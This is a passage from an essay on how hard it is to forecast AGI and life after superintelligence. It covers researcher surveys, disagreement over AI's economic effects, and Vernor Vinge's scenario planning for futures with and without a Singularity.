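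Researchers don't even agree on whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published research on AI, defining AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. The poll is too small to show how common either view is among researchers. But if they can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, they will struggle to score forecasts of when it would.

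### The society that follows

Forecasts about society have had one clear success so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says it hasn't had one. But this success concerns the run-up to superintelligence, the part of the future that Vinge thought we might be learning to predict.

The LEAP panel rated AI's long-term importance on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, in which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. In spring 2026 experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Among those who had also answered in 2025, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. But a rating like this gives very little idea of how people will live, since someone in 1880 could have rated electricity correctly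 without foreseeing television.

Better forecasts of AI's abilities won't settle the dispute over its economic effects, because people who assume the same abilities still disagree about those effects. The investment writer Joachim Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who were asked to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, towards something like AGI. Every group except the AI industry specialists still expected economic growth of no more than 4% a year. Roodman's and Davidson's models, by contrast, allow growth to become explosive once machines can replace human researchers.

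The same is true of the worst outcomes. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers put the average chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at about 18%. Half gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it at least 25%. On the general version of the question, the median had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. These numbers are opinions about an unprecedented event, so nobody can check them against past cases.

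The fears researchers report also depend on the question they are asked. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher who read thousands of such answers writes, in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the concerns were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than extinction. These answers are compatible with a belief in serious risk, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more from day to day about fake videos.

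Asking experts to predict their own future opinions also makes their answers hard to interpret. LEAP has asked panelists about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Critics objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers, and it revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. One problem was that the question involved predicting what panelists would later say. A panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario might think there is a 30% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, or might be sure that progress will be middling and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid.

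AI systems could become better forecasters than people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best ones already match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But it is unclear how well they can answer conditional questions, such as how the stock market would react if a particular party won. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these.

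Questions about life after superintelligence are all conditional. They include whether governments could control a company that built it first, and whether people would still earn wages. An AI forecaster can build a track record on elections because elections keep happening, but no one can grade its answers about life after superintelligence until superintelligence exists.

Knowledge of the aftermath has grown in one modest way. In 2014 it was reasonable to wonder whether the first very capable machines would be hand-written programs, copies of human brains or something else. Most forecasters now expect large neural networks that companies train on human writing and other data. People who want to know what a superintelligence might do can at least study today's networks as its likely predecessors, though they still don't know how closely it will resemble them.

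### Planning without a date

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future without predicting which future will happen. A planner picks a few very different possibilities, works out the early signs of each, and looks for actions that would help in several. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge presented four scenarios, three of which depended on what happened to Moore's law. He recommended watching for symptoms of each, and perhaps preventing a future you didn't like. He admitted the method doesn't cover all surprises, but he thought it gave people more flexibility than "betting the farm on one vision of the future".

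Two years later he applied it to his own best-known prediction. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that events after the Singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which would make long-term planning impractical. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely future apart from a catastrophe. But if it did not happen, plans for the next fifty years and beyond could matter a great deal.

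One plausible reason for it to fail, he thought, was that people would never learn to write the software. He called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and listed its possible symptoms in roughly the order they would appear:

- Creating software remains a job for software engineering.
- Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise it.
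- Attempts at total automation fail too. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point.
- Demand for better hardware falls because nobody can use it properly. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends before it reaches any physical limit.
- Research on new materials stagnates, partly for lack of better computers.

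By 2040, in this scenario, nerds in old people's homes are asking, "But ... but, where's the Singularity?"

The main symptoms of the future that Vinge took seriously in 2007 haven't appeared so far. Coding agents have become much more useful and popular, and AI companies are building giant data centres because they can put so much hardware to use. This is some of the best evidence for Dvorsky's premise, although it doesn't come from anyone's predicted date. That future now looks much less likely, but it could still happen in a milder form if AGI needs a fundamental discovery, as half of Cybernews's respondents think, and nobody makes one.

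Vinge also sketched three longer futures without a Singularity. He drew them as curves of technological power against population, so that tens of thousands of years would fit on one graph. In "A Return to MADness", nuclear powers go back to threatening one another with mutual destruction, and a nuclear war destroys much of what people have built in a single afternoon. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and everyone becomes well off. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared that this third future was much more plausible than the Golden Age.

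He recommended research on longer, healthier lives without knowing which of these would happen. He thought it would help in most of them, because people who expect to be around in 500 years have a reason to care what the world will be like then. He also wanted cheaper space launches, so that people could found self-sufficient settlements elsewhere and survive a disaster on Earth.

Mowshowitz reasons similarly about AI in 2026. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there will be no superintelligence in 2027, or if it fails when the crucial events take longer. Someone who accepts this can decide what to do without first choosing between the AI Futures Project's date and the LEAP panel's.

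Scenarios can't show how likely each future is, and in the 2007 talk Vinge repeatedly answered his own questions with "Who knows?" He thought experience would be a better guide than imagination. A person can't work out the effects of their diet from their own life, but doctors can learn a lot by following thousands of people for decades, as they did in the American town of Framingham. Civilisation has only one history to study. Vinge suggested that if people ever settled other stars, there might eventually be thousands of separate human histories, which people could compare by radio.
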